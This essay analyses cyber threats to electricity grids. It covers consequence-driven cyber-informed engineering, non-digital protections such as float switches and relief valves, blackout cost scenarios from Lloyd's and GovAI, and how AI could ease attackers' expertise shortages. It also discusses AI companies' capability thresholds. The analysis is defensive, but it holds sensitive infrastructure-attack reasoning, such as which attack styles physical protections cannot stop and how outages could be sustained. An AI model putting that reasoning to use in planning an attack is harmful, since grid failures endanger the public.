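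The laboratory's researchers spent years closing vulnerabilities in energy systems, concluded that nobody could patch them all, and adopted this premise. *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Benefits Quantification* (Rebori-Carretero, Graham and colleagues, 2024), a study by the US research organisation MITRE, cites a count of 26,447 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023, nearly 1,500 more than the year before.

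AI strengthens the case for taking dangerous functions out of digital reach because it finds flaws faster than operators can install fixes. *Testimony of Joshua Corman* (2026) made this point to the US Congress in May. Corman runs a project to protect water utilities for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. He said that Anthropic had given a group of companies early access to its Mythos model so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them, and that the group included no maker of industrial control systems.

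Another reason for the premise is that nobody can directly measure how secure a company is. Many companies instead use maturity models, which score habits such as how regularly staff review access rights. The preface to Idaho National Laboratory's *Countering Cyber Sabotage*, a book on CCE, warns that a company with high scores could still suffer an attack that destroys equipment with a long lead time.

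Few real attackers have all the advantages this premise assumes, but it lets engineers work on the one stage of an attack that does not depend on the intruder's hacking skill. In the earlier example, a group had a 1% chance of completing its attack and a 10% chance of succeeding at the last stage, which was causing a serious physical effect. If AI made the earlier stages certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise to 10%. If engineers had already cut the chance at the last stage from 10% to 0.1%, the AI-assisted group would succeed only 0.1% of the time, a tenth as often as the original group without AI. These figures are invented, and the gain depends on the physical protection working as well against an expert as against a beginner. Protections without software come closest to this.

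### Ranking the worst outcomes

In the first phase of CCE, engineers, operators and security staff decide which events would be catastrophic for their company. They first agree on which events to consider and how large a loss must be to matter. For example, they might include any outage involving the company's transmission lines or substations that would cost more than $1 million to repair. The team then lists possible events, including accidents and natural disasters because they show what can go wrong with the equipment. It drops any event that nobody could cause by digital means and scores the rest.

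Freeman and colleagues give six example criteria that electricity industry specialists developed. An event scores 0 on a criterion if its effect is inconsequential, and 1, 3 or 5 otherwise.

| Criterion | Weight | Low (1 point) | Medium (3 points) | High (5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area: customer demand cut off | 3 | Under 300 MW | 301 to 1,500 MW | Over 1,500 MW |
| Duration: time until customers have power | 3 | Under 1 day | 1 to 5 days | 5 days or longer |
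| Breadth: how widely the attack affects equipment | 3 | Staff can recover with resources at hand | Recovery needs extra people or time | Many scattered devices, recovery time unknown |
| Confidence in the restored system | 2 | Owner can restore it and trust it | Owner lacks the resources to restore trust | Owner can restore it but cannot trust it |
| Safety | 2 | Risk only on site | Risk beyond the fence | Possible deaths |
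| Cost | 1 | Affordable | Years of financial recovery | Possible bankruptcy |

Area and duration also have separate thresholds for lost generating capacity. There, a high duration score means an outage of more than a month.

The severity score is the weighted total as a percentage of the maximum, which is 70 points with these weights:

score = 100 × (3 × area + 3 × duration + 3 × breadth + 2 × confidence + 2 × safety + cost) ÷ 70

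The published example is an accident at a new power station. A power interruption disabled the control system, and a steam turbine was wrecked. Repairs cost $12 million, and lost income came to $30 million. The scorers gave area 1 point, because the utility could supply its customers from elsewhere, and duration 5, because they thought repairs took more than a month. Breadth and confidence each got 3, safety 1 and cost 3. The weighted total is 3 + 15 + 9 + 6 + 2 + 3 = 38, a score of 54%.

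These scores add the size and length of an outage, whereas customer-hours multiply them. The turbine received 18 points for area and duration combined, although its loss apparently left nobody without power. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal would also have received 18 points, 15 for area and 3 for duration, if an attacker had caused it. The score includes the company's own losses, so it is a better guide to what a company should protect than to how much the public would suffer.

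The duration scale for customers stops at five days, so a six-day blackout and a two-year wait for a transformer would each earn 5 points. A team most worried about replacement time would need to add a higher band, and Freeman and colleagues encourage companies to adapt the criteria and weights. In their version, duration accounts for 3 of the 14 units of weight, the same as area and breadth. The industry specialists who chose the weights evidently did not think duration alone decides severity.

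Scoring relies on judgement, so the team discusses large disagreements and records its reasons. If it cannot score an event on one criterion, it leaves that criterion out of both the event's score and the maximum possible score, so that missing information does not make the event look less serious. The company's leaders then review the top events, because the remaining phases need their money and staff.

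### From a list of disasters to a design

In the second phase, the team maps everything involved in each top event, including equipment, maintenance, suppliers and contractors. It looks for "unverified trust", where a system relies on a device, message or person that nobody checks. This can narrow the work considerably. Oberhaus describes a natural gas company that wanted to know how a cyberattack could interrupt fuel to power stations. The team examined thousands of miles of pipeline and reduced its concerns to a short list of assets to secure.

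The finished map would be very useful to an attacker, even if each fact in it looked harmless on its own. Freeman and colleagues therefore advise companies to decide how to protect the information before collecting it, and to let people see only the parts they need.

In the third phase, the team reviews how an attacker could reach the critical functions, so that it knows where protection would help most.

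The team designs the defences in the fourth phase of CCE. A protection is a measure that makes the event impossible to cause by digital means, and a mitigation is one that helps staff detect, contain or recover from an attack. Teams look for protections first and use mitigations where a protection would be impractical.

Mitigations can still make a large difference. One Ukrainian power company found an intruder in its office network months before the 2015 blackout and took action. It failed to remove the intruder's access, but Freeman and colleagues think the trouble this caused the intruder may have spared the company from the attack. None of the companies that had outages had noticed anything beforehand.

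#### An overfilled tank

Freeman and colleagues use the example of a storage tank at an industrial plant to illustrate a protection. A small industrial computer controls the pump that fills the tank. If the liquid is toxic or flammable, an overflow might be one of the plant's worst events.

Ordinary security measures for the computer, such as passwords, a separate network and monitoring, make an overflow less likely, but an intruder who got past them could still cause one. The redesign adds a float switch inside the tank. When the liquid reaches a set height, it lifts the float and the switch cuts power to the pump, even if the computer is still signaling the pump to run. Because the switch is separate from the computer and takes no commands, an intruder cannot cause the overflow by digital means alone.

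The switch does not prevent an intruder from stopping the pump, so if an empty tank is also dangerous, it needs separate protection. Floats can also stick. If the switch failed one time in a hundred when the tank was too full, an intruder in full control of the computer would have a 1% chance of causing an overflow, which would be certain without the switch. A second switch with the same failure rate would reduce the chance to 0.01% if the two failed independently. The benefit would be much smaller if the same sticky liquid could jam both floats, which is a reason to use two different kinds of switch and test them regularly.

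The switch might also cut the power when the tank is not full. That would be a nuisance in most plants, but it could be serious if the tank held cooling water. Freeman and colleagues recommend a cost-benefit review before any change, to catch new risks like this one.

### The principles of cyber-informed engineering

CCE suits an operator that already has a system and wants to remove its worst weaknesses. CIE covers any engineering project, from the first sketch to the retirement of the equipment. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024) pairs CIE's twelve principles with questions for the design team, which are paraphrased here. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Guidance* (2023) groups the first six as design and operational principles and the other six as organisational.

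| Principle | Question for the design team |
|---|---|
| Consequence-focused design | Which functions must not fail, and which outcomes must we prevent? |
| Engineered controls | What can we build in to block an attack or limit its damage? |
| Secure information architecture | How do we stop anyone from tampering with important data? |
| Design simplification | Which features could we do without? |
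| Layered defences | Which combination of defences would work best? |
| Active defence | How will we prepare to respond to an attack? |
| Interdependency evaluation | Which systems could harm ours, and which could ours harm? |
| Digital asset awareness | Where are our digital devices, and what could they do? |
| Cyber-secure supply chain controls | How do we make sure that suppliers meet our security needs? |
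| Planned resilience | How will we keep working when part of the system fails? |
| Engineering information control | Who needs to know how the system works? |
| Organisational culture | How do we make security part of everyone's job? |

The first principle guides how a team applies the others. Once the team knows which outcomes it must prevent, it can choose where to simplify the design, which data to protect and which suppliers to question most closely.

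Ordinary network security aims to keep intruders out of computers, or to find and remove them. Cyber-informed engineering (CIE) limits the physical harm an intruder could do even with full digital access, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering*. A summary of the laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* says that CIE complements existing security standards without replacing them, and that the guide is meant for the engineers who design and run physical equipment. These engineers do not have to become security experts, because many of the best protections are ordinary engineering.

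CIE is also looser than CCE. The guide offers questions to consider at each stage of a project, but no fixed procedure. Sam Chanoski of the laboratory says in Control Global's *Cyber-informed engineering protects proactively* that CCE was the first widely used way of applying CIE's principles. A small utility might apply a few CIE questions to a new pump or substation. *Testimony of Virginia Wright* (Wright, 2026), given by the manager of the laboratory's CIE programme, recommends the more rigorous CCE for the most consequential facilities.

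### What the protections look like

*Engineering-In Cybersecurity* (Wright and Sachs, 2023) ranks defences using a hierarchy from workplace safety. The most effective is to eliminate the digital function that makes a harmful event possible, though this is rarely feasible. The next best is to substitute something less dangerous, followed by adding an engineered control such as a manual override. Written procedures are cheap but weaker, because they depend on people following them. The last resort is protective equipment, which shields people from an event without preventing it.

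#### Physical limits and non-digital devices

A spring holds a pressure relief valve shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open, and no computer command can change the strength of the spring. Large transformers commonly have one of these valves on their oil tanks. It cannot save a coil that has already failed, but it can reduce the chance that the tank bursts and fire spreads to the next transformer.

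Curtis St. Michel, who helped create CCE, recommends relief devices and time-delay relays in Industrial Cyber's *Harnessing power of CIE, CCE methodologies to build resilience across critical infrastructure*. A time-delay relay makes a machine wait a set period before acting on a command. The Institute for Security and Technology's *UnDisruptable27 newsletter issue 6* reports Wright's example of a relay with no network connection that keeps pumps from burning out when they receive a flood of commands. The pump may still stop, but the operator can restart it without waiting for a new motor.

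Wright and Sachs warn that an engineered control must not depend on a digital mechanism. This matters on the grid because most modern protective relays are small computers. If such a relay failed, as two did in the Polish attack, a simple temperature switch wired directly to a breaker could still disconnect an overheating transformer. But such devices usually record nothing about a fault, and technicians have to test them on site.

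#### Manual operation

Crews in Ukraine and at some American water utilities have limited the effects of attacks by operating equipment by hand. Wright told Congress that this ability has saved lives and sped up recovery in the water industry, and that utilities have it partly because their equipment is old. She warned them not to lose it as they modernise. Corman says that some new systems will not run without an internet connection and others may have no manual backup.

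Staff, like machines, can lose the ability to run a plant without its computers. Corman cites a survey in which 57% of water operators expected to retire within ten years, and many of them probably know how to do this. Wright recommends an exercise called a "Day without Automation", in which staff work out whether they could operate if their digital systems were unavailable or unreliable. The exercise costs little and can reveal a missing hand crank or a forgotten procedure before an attack.

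#### One-way links and unnecessary functions

Utilities often want readings from the control system in their office computers, for example to plan maintenance. A one-way data link, or data diode, can supply them without opening a route back. In a typical design, the control side has only a transmitter and the office side has only a receiver, so no change to the software on either side can make the link carry signals in the other direction. An intruder might still arrive by another route, such as a contractor's laptop. A substation operated remotely from a control centre also still needs a link that carries commands.

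Sometimes the best option is to remove a function. Wright and Lampe point out that bought equipment often has more features than its owner needs, and that hiding a feature from authorised users does not keep it from an intruder. If engineers cannot remove a feature, they can set an alarm for its use or block its commands at the edge of the network. Corman argues that a utility that cannot afford to protect a connection should not have it, and that many new systems arrive connected by default with no business reason.

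Removing unnecessary access can be quick. In October 2024, the security company Censys found nearly 400 control interfaces for water systems on the public internet, 40 of which required no log-in. Censys alerted the manufacturer and EPA, which worked with the utilities. By May 2025, fewer than 6% of the systems still allowed strangers to view or use them, according to Wright.

#### Starting with the order form

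Wright and Lampe's workbook describes a fictional utility that must build a substation for a 1,000-megawatt data centre. The customer can tolerate an outage of a couple of hours at most. The industry's mandatory rules would class the substation as "low impact", and the utility judges that the requirements for that category would not protect it well enough. In the exercise, engineers consider whether each of the worst events has a physical protection, which digital functions nobody explicitly needs, and whether staff could run the automated systems by hand.

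Safeguards that work independently of digital controls are cheaper to add if a utility specifies them before ordering equipment. A transformer ordered in 2026 may arrive in 2029 and stay in service until the 2060s. If the utility forgets to specify an independent temperature switch, it may have to add one later during a planned outage.

### Adoption and cost

CCE began in 2016 with $300,000 from the laboratory's own research budget, and Florida Power and Light was the first company to try it. Oberhaus reported in July 2025 that federal funding since 2018 had passed $40 million, roughly the cost of four large transformers at the highest price utilities gave GAO. The laboratory had completed more than 35 engagements, including training, with major utilities and defence installations, and had licensed the method to 11 companies. The United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities, so these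 engagements covered only a small fraction of them.

CIE has spread further, mainly through teaching and the water industry. The laboratory counts more than 22 universities that include it in engineering courses or certificates. The American Water Works Association has published CIE guidance for its members. Idaho has built CIE into its process for awarding grants and loans for water projects. Wright reported that 66% of the projects funded for 2026 committed to using it, rising to 85% for 2027. These are only commitments, and nobody has published how many projects have installed a physical protection as a result. There are no comparable figures for electricity companies.

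A full CCE engagement takes 9 to 12 months, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering*. The company supplies 6 to 12 people, whose combined work amounts to one or two full-time jobs. They take part in up to a dozen video calls and four to six site meetings of two or three days each. If a full-time engineer costs $200,000 a year, the staff time costs $150,000 to $400,000, or at most 4% of the price of a $10 million transformer. This estimate leaves out the laboratory's own time and the cost of any changes to equipment.

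Small utilities may be unable to spare even one engineer. Some consultants offer shorter versions, informally called CCE Lite. Ed Suhler of the security company Mission Secure told Industrial Cyber that many operators already know what could go wrong and how bad it would be, so his company begins by looking for ways to prevent it. This saves time but may miss an event that the operator has not thought of.

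Changes to equipment can be modest. Andrew Ohrt, a co-author of the water association's guidance, told Water Online (2025) that about 80% of the changes water utilities need are relatively straightforward, and that the work is easier for small utilities. Grid equipment may cost more to change because crews often have to take a line or transformer out of service first.

### How good the evidence is

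No published study shows that CCE or CIE has reduced outages or damage on a working grid. Rebori-Carretero and colleagues, whom the laboratory asked to find ways of measuring the benefits, explain that this is difficult because victims seldom publish detailed losses and researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without CIE. The best test would be to study a company that suffered a serious attack, adopted CIE and then suffered a similar attack. Attacks on power systems are so rare that researchers could wait decades for such a case.

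The evidence cited that early spending pays off comes from other fields. In a study of American healthcare, data protection for medical records cost organisations about $1.6 million on average when they adopted it in advance, and about $11.3 million after an incident. In another model, security spending returned 21% when developers invested early in a software project and 12% when they waited until testing. Both findings support early design in general, but medical records and software are poor guides to substations.

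MITRE proposes a scale on which a company scores its use of each principle. The company could use it to track its progress, but like a maturity model, it measures what the company does and not how much harm that prevents.

The case studies also give little detail. Oberhaus describes the Florida trial as a success that fundamentally changed how the company ran its digital systems, but gives no figures. Tony Turner, whose company Opswright holds a licence for CCE, told Industrial Cyber that little public information exists about successes or failures. He thinks the electricity industry's continuing work on the method shows that it is paying off, but companies might also continue because regulators approve or because federal money covers part of the cost. The laboratory and its licensees have an interest in the method's reputation.

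Real incidents provide better evidence for individual features, such as the manual controls in Ukraine and the backups at the second Polish plant. Utilities had most of these features for other reasons, so these incidents support the engineering but don't show that a formal programme would lead more companies to adopt it.

### Old equipment and remote control

Cyber-informed engineering (CIE) works best at the start of a project, but most of the equipment the grid will use in 2030 is already in service. Its designers often assumed that nobody outside the site could reach it, and its owners may not be able to change its software.

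Supporters reply that a separate device can protect a machine without changing its software, as the float switch does. Suhler says his company has used CCE successfully in both existing and planned energy facilities. Idaho National Laboratory's *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* also covers both. Replacing old equipment can even make matters worse if the new version has no manual control.

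Removing remote functions makes routine outages longer. Suppose a substation serving 20,000 customers has two brief faults a year. Operators can reconnect everyone remotely in 10 minutes, while a crew would need two hours to get there and do it by hand. Removing remote control would then add about 73,000 customer-hours of outage a year. If an attack left the same customers waiting 20 days for equipment, they would lose 9.6 million customer-hours. Removing remote control would reduce total outage time only if it prevented an attack that had more than a 0.76% chance of happening each year, or about one in 130.

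Few utilities could estimate that chance reliably, but they can often avoid the choice. They could keep remote switching for ending ordinary outages but require staff to visit the site to change the transformer's protection settings. Staff rarely change those settings, so this would add little travel. Even with an independent temperature switch added to the transformer, daily operation would be almost unchanged.

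### Insiders and suppliers

A protection that stops every digital attack may not stop an employee from sabotaging equipment by hand. CCE starts by assuming that attackers have physical access, but Freeman and colleagues claim only that the float switch prevents an overflow by digital means alone. Locks, alarms and a rule that two people must approve removing a safety device can reduce the remaining risk. Someone who has to visit each site also cannot sabotage many of them at once, as a remote attacker might.

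Utilities rarely know everything inside the equipment they buy. Corman warns that flaws in freely shared software may affect industrial products whose makers have no full list of the parts they used. The US Department of Energy sponsors CyTRICS, a programme in which six national laboratories test important control components and help manufacturers fix them. The executive order of August 2026 lets the government block some foreign equipment.

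Non-digital protections reduce the work involved in both tasks. A utility needs less confidence in the maker of a digital controller if an independent device limits what the controller can do. The independent device also has suppliers, and a batch of faulty switches could disable the protection at many sites, but testing a switch is much easier than checking a large program.

### Blackouts that break nothing

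Physical protections help least against attacks that aren't meant to damage equipment. A relief valve or a temperature switch cannot stop an intruder from disconnecting lines, and a cascading blackout can spread through a grid even when all its machines are undamaged. Protective devices can make a blackout worse, because each generator they disconnect leaves the grid with less power and less control over its voltage. Engineers therefore have to check how protections behave together across the grid, as well as whether each one saves its own machine.

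CCE can still help, because its first phase ranks events by their effect on customers as well as by damage. A team could put a long blackout with no broken equipment at the top of its list. But no single device would make that event impossible, so the team would have to rely mostly on mitigations, such as clean copies of software, staff who can switch by hand and black-start generators. CIE's principle of planned resilience also covers this kind of preparation. Wright and Lampe advise teams to plan and practise running at reduced capacity, including when they cannot trust the data on their screens.

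Physical protection often turns an outage that would last until equipment is replaced into a reversible one. Suppose a protective device shuts down a transformer before it overheats, and technicians take eight hours to check and restart it. If 20,000 customers depend on the transformer, they lose 160,000 customer-hours, compared with 9.6 million if they had waited 20 days for a replacement. But if the intruder could cause the same shutdown every day for 20 days, the loss would reach 3.2 million customer-hours, a third of the loss from destroying the transformer. Preventing repeated shutdowns depends on removing the intruder from the control system, or on running the substation without that system until engineers can trust it again.

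## Scenarios of catastrophic attack and what limits them

Nobody knows how well such protections would hold against a large, coordinated attack, because no grid has faced one. Analysts estimate the possible harm using scenarios, which combine assumptions about attackers, equipment and repairs. An insurance market and a university published a detailed scenario for the United States in 2015, and GovAI published another in 2026.

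### The size of a $100 billion blackout

In a July 2026 GovAI study, Matthew van der Merwe estimated how large a blackout would have to be to cause $100 billion in damage. About 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused at most 1.35 million customer-hours of lost supply. If a hundred million people lost power for 168 hours, the loss would be 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as many. The true ratio is somewhat smaller because several people usually share one customer account.

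GovAI's figures imply a cost of about $143 per person per day without power. The accidental blackout of August 2003 provides a check on that rate. ELCON, a group representing large industrial electricity users, reports in *The Economic Impacts of the August 2003 Blackout* (2004) that the blackout affected more than 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to Johansmeyer's *Lights Out* (2025), it lasted at least 29 hours. If 50 million people had each lost power for 29 hours, the cost at GovAI's rate would be about $8.6 billion. The usual estimates for the United States run from $4 billion to $10 billion, so the rate looks reasonable, at least for a short blackout.

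The same rate gives the number of days that a blackout of a given size would have to last to cause a given loss.

| People without power | Days to reach $10 billion | Days to reach $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.7 | 7 |
| 50 million | 1.4 | 14 |
| 10 million | 7 | 70 |
| 1 million | 70 | 700 |

A flat rate is a simplification, since the cost of each day changes as an outage goes on. But the table suggests that replacement time would matter more the fewer people an attack cuts off, because the cost then depends more on damage that nobody can repair or bypass. In 2025 the operators in Spain and Portugal restored their intact grids in less than a day, so an outage in the top row could cost $10 billion even if no equipment were damaged. In the bottom row, a million people would have to go without power for 700 days (100 weeks) to lose $100 billion. That is within the range of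 lead times for a large transformer, but their utility would almost certainly find some other supply long before then.

### Coordination as the limit

GovAI found no single technical obstacle to such an attack. It concluded that the limiting factor is operational capacity, meaning the ability to apply many different skills to many targets in one campaign.

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, published by the research organisation RAND, comes to a similar view from the history of cyber operations. Governments have long described cyber weapons as strategic, but have nearly always used them for limited, tactical purposes. Sulmeyer says this is because attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do, secrecy rules get in the way, and there are too few experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. He argues that the shortage of experts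 has been the tightest limit and is the one AI agents will relieve most.

If he is right, AI is easing the constraint that GovAI identified, but more expert labour would not remove all of it. An attacker would still have to predict how a grid will behave when several parts fail, and cannot rehearse that on the real network. The Frenos study tested how well models plan an attack but not whether they can run many operations at once.

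#### What this means for AI companies

Many AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. GovAI advises against using the $100 billion grid attack to trigger safeguards that are costly and specific to that scenario. It argues that an AI system that let low-skilled groups carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other fields, so companies would need strong safeguards anyway. The most capable states may already be able to carry it out. AI would make the attack easier for them, but outside active conflict the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them, so AI's effect on the risk is unclear.

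The argument is less reassuring about states between those extremes. Iran's hackers repeatedly attacked foreign infrastructure in 2026, and Iran has fewer experts than the leading powers. A state like that might be willing to cause more harm than it can today, and AI could make the most difference there.

GovAI judges that attacks causing $10 billion in damage are qualitatively easier, and that this figure may be a more useful threshold for AI companies. It is roughly equal to the upper estimates of the 2003 blackout's cost. GovAI still considers the larger scenario useful for understanding smaller attacks on infrastructure.

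A company must turn any damage figure into a test before it can use it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of the main AI companies and classifies both of OpenAI's, "high" and "critical", as capability-based. The critical level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. To link capability to harm, the paper relies on tests in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a practice corporate network. It describes these tests as the best public proxy for success in real attacks, but not a direct estimate.

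The number of spare transformers a country has affects how much damage a model could help cause, but not the model's score on a practice office network, which has no transformers. Companies that set thresholds by damage therefore rely partly on equipment stocks that they neither control nor measure.

### The Lloyd's scenario

The University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies developed the older scenario for *Business Blackout* (2015), a report from the insurance market Lloyd's. Attackers damage generators that supply the north-eastern United States, which destabilizes the regional grid and leaves 93 million people without power. Lloyd's wanted to know which insurance policies would have to pay out. It called the event improbable but technologically possible, and gave three variants.

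| Variant | Time until 90% have power | Average days without power | Average time damaged generators are out | Direct losses | Economic output lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, shorter | 2 weeks | 3.8 | 3.5 months | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Standard, longer | 3 weeks | 8.1 | 4.5 months | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 4 weeks | 13.8 | 5.5 months | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

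In every variant, most people have power again months before the damaged generators return to service. Other power stations take over, and the busiest areas have rolling blackouts while crews work. About half the region has power within three days. The last areas wait up to two weeks in the shorter variant because the utilities do not understand why the generators failed and will not reconnect healthy machines that might fail the same way. They judge lost revenue to be the smaller risk.

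This weakens the strong claim that replacement time decides severity. The scenario includes the kind of destruction that supporters of the claim fear, yet uncertainty about the cause delays restoring power to the last customers. However, the restoration times are modelling assumptions that have not been confirmed on a real grid. They also concern generators, and other generators in the region can often make up for a lost one. A transformer that carries a district's whole supply is harder to do without.

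#### How the trillion-dollar figure arises

The direct losses are mostly sales that businesses in the blackout area could not make. They rise in proportion to time without power, at about $173 per person per day in all three variants. The larger totals come from a model of the whole economy. The Cambridge researchers assumed that the affected region would lose half its consumption and half its labour productivity for as long as the power was off. The region holds 29.5% of the US population, and the average outage in the shorter variant is 3.78 days out of a quarter of about 91 days:

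0.295 × (3.78 ÷ 91) × 0.5 ≈ 0.6%

The researchers therefore cut national consumption and labour productivity in the model by 0.6% for that quarter. They also stopped the region's exports during the outage and lowered market confidence by 5%, or by 20% in the extreme variant. They then compared five years of economic output with and without the attack, and found that output returned to its normal path before the end of the third year.

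Three quarters of the $243 billion therefore comes from effects beyond the direct losses, such as broken supply chains and lost confidence. No long blackout in a rich country has been large enough to test estimates of those effects, and a different assumption about confidence would change the total considerably.

### Johansmeyer's criticism

Johansmeyer, who works in reinsurance and studies the field at the University of Kent, thinks the Lloyd's figures are badly out of line with history. The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion. Lloyd's assumed that roughly twice as many people would be affected, but estimated a loss more than 24 times as large.

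Most of that gap disappears when comparable measures are used. The 2003 blackout caused about 60 million person-days without power if everyone waited 29 hours. The shorter Lloyd's variant causes 352 million, nearly six times as many, because more people lose power and they wait longer to get it back. Its direct losses of $61 billion are also about six times the top estimate for 2003. The remaining factor of four comes from counting five years of lost output, a much wider measure than the 2003 estimates. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. If the top 2003 estimate is right, the direct losses are about what that blackout would suggest, and the criticism applies mainly to the indirect losses.

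Johansmeyer makes a stronger case for doubting that such a long blackout would happen at all. He cites a count of only 34 major blackouts worldwide that lasted more than 100 hours between 1965 and 2015, most caused by natural disasters. He also reviewed 873 cyber operations from 2005 to 2023 in a public Council on Foreign Relations database. Eight, fewer than 1%, destroyed data or sabotaged operations in the energy sector, and none caused lasting disruption.

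Johansmeyer attributes this to reversibility, meaning how easily and quickly victims can undo the damage. In its war in Ukraine, Russia got far more from missiles than from hacking. The attack that Ukrainian defenders stopped in April 2022 used software designed to slow the restoration of power, so the attackers evidently saw reversibility as a problem. Johansmeyer thinks an outage of a week or more would have been unlikely even if the attack had succeeded.

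He mainly argues against the fear that a blackout would bring riots. Lloyd's describes looting and unrest that grow worse in the second week. In New York in 1977, unrest caused up to 80% of the damage from a 25-hour blackout. But a similar blackout in 1965 caused no unrest, and neither did the one in 2003. Hurricane Ida in 2021 cut off power to more than a million households in Louisiana, in extreme heat and during a pandemic, without causing unrest. A scenario that assumes riots therefore adds one rare event to another, though the 1977 blackout shows that riots can be costly.

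Johansmeyer's argument supports the idea that replacement time matters, perhaps more than he intended. If cyberattacks do little harm because victims can undo the damage, then an attack that destroyed a machine that takes two years to replace would be an exception. He and the people who worry about transformers agree that such damage would make an attack severe, but they disagree about whether hackers can cause it.

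### What a short record can show

The record is good evidence about ordinary attacks but much weaker evidence about rare events. Eleven years have passed since the first cyberattack to black out part of a grid. If a catastrophic attack had a 0.5% chance of happening each year, there would be about a 95% chance of going eleven years without one. If the yearly chance were 5%, the chance of going eleven years without one would still be 57%. It would fall to one in twenty only if the yearly chance were about 24%.

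So the record can rule out a catastrophe every few years, but not one every twenty years or so. It is also consistent with Lloyd's judgment that its scenario was likely enough to fall within the 1-in-200-year standard (0.5% a year) for events that insurers must be able to withstand.

The record of past attacks also doesn't show whether attackers were unable to do more or chose not to. A state able to black out a rival's grid might save that ability for a war. Russia's conduct in Ukraine is the best evidence that causing such a blackout is difficult, because Russia was already at war, but it covers only one attacker and one grid.

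The record of attacks from a period when expertise was scarce may mislead once expertise is widely available. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on access to advanced AI, argues that skilled labour was the main limit on the number of attacks and that this limit is disappearing. It also cites the International Monetary Fund's 2024 finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. Johansmeyer, by contrast, found that more than 90% of the losses from major cyber catastrophes since 1998 came in the first ten years, and he attributes the later decline to better security. The two findings measure different things, and neither is specific to power grids.

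Johansmeyer acknowledges that the lack of a precedent does not rule out escalation, but he asks anyone who predicts an unprecedented event to justify the prediction strongly. It is fair to hold the claim that AI will help attackers destroy transformers to the same standard.

### The claim about transformers in *Superintelligence Strategy*

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states treat advanced AI somewhat as they treat nuclear weapons. They briefly discuss power grids, writing that grids are more fragile than they may appear and that hackers could damage transformers, which can take years to replace. They say only states and highly skilled operatives could mount such an attack now, but AI could give others the means.

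Their evidence varies in strength. Lead times of 80 to 210 weeks support the claim that replacement can take years. They cite a Department of Homeland Security warning for the claim that AI would help malicious actors, and tests and incidents since 2025 seem to support it. They offer no engineering source for the intermediate step, that a cyberattack could destroy the transformers. Their example of a destructive attack is Stuxnet, which wrecked centrifuges and was backed by two states.

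The argument depends mostly on that middle step. The passage does not discuss the relays that would disconnect an overloaded transformer, the neighbouring equipment that could take over its load, or the spares in storage. The idea has some basis, since the Aurora test showed that digital commands can wreck a generator, and relays can fail. But the passage gives readers no way to judge how likely this step is.

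They give better support for a related argument about what they call "patch lag", that infrastructure operators' slowness in fixing software flaws gives attackers the advantage as AI finds flaws faster. But that argument is about getting in and gaining control, and it doesn't establish how much damage follows.

### Keeping a grid down without breaking it

An attacker might cause a long outage by repeatedly interrupting the recovery. GovAI includes a sustained cascading blackout as one of its two routes to $100 billion in damage, and the software that Ukrainian defenders found in 2022 was a step toward such an attack. In the Lloyd's scenario, an outage may also last longer because utilities that no longer trust their systems keep healthy equipment switched off.

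Attackers have to keep their access to sustain an outage that doesn't destroy equipment, while a broken transformer stays out of service until it is repaired or replaced. Each day, defenders learn more, cut more connections and move more work to manual control, none of which makes a replacement transformer arrive sooner. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance each day of shutting the intruders out for good. The outage then has a 48% chance of lasting more than a week and a 4% chance of lasting more than 30 days. If the daily chance is 30%, those figures fall to 8% and almost zero.

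The reply works for outages of several months, but it is not enough to support the strong claim, because GovAI's $100 billion blackout needs to last only a week. An attacker who could cut off power to 100 million people at once, and had even a modest chance of preventing recovery for seven days, could cause a catastrophe even if no replacement equipment had to be manufactured. Nobody knows whether a real grid operator's daily chance of restoring power is closer to 10% or 30%, or much higher, and this is one of the most useful things to find out. Exercises in which operators restore a grid against an active opponent would help estimate it.

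### Losses with the equipment intact

Businesses lose money in a blackout whether or not equipment is damaged. In the shorter Lloyd's variant, insurers pay about $630 million for damage to generators, or 3% of the $21.4 billion in total claims. Companies that lost power, or depended on others that did, account for far more. The 2025 Iberian blackout left the grid's heavy equipment intact, but early estimates of its cost ran as high as €4.5 billion. Johansmeyer thinks the estimates vary too widely to rely on.

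A computer worm could do as much economic damage as the blackout in GovAI's grid study without cutting power or disabling any transformers. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, also from July 2026, examines self-spreading software that destroys data. It estimates that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion, and that worse versions could plausibly have cost around $100 billion. An accidental feature halted WannaCry after seven hours.

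A defender of the strong claim could answer that it concerns attacks on grids, where the length of the outage determines the cost. The Lloyd's modelling gives this some support. Lost output per person-day without power rises from $691 in the shorter variant to $796 in the extreme one, because companies relocate and investors look elsewhere as the weeks pass. Sue Wing and colleagues, however, found that the cost per day fell over a fortnight in Illinois. The results may differ because Lloyd's counts five years of after-effects.

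The cost of an outage depends on how many people lose power as well as how long it lasts. Slow equipment replacement can leave a small area without power for a very long time, but a day-long blackout across several states can cost just as much.

### Likelihood as well as severity

A government with a limited budget has to weigh how likely each attack is. If a $10 billion attack is more than ten times as likely as a $100 billion one, it accounts for more of the expected loss. GovAI thinks the smaller attack is qualitatively easier, and some attackers would have reason to prefer it. In one scenario that Murray and colleagues modelled, a leading state cuts power to about a million customers during a crisis. It wants to cause billions of dollars in losses and shake public confidence without doing harm that would certainly provoke retaliation.

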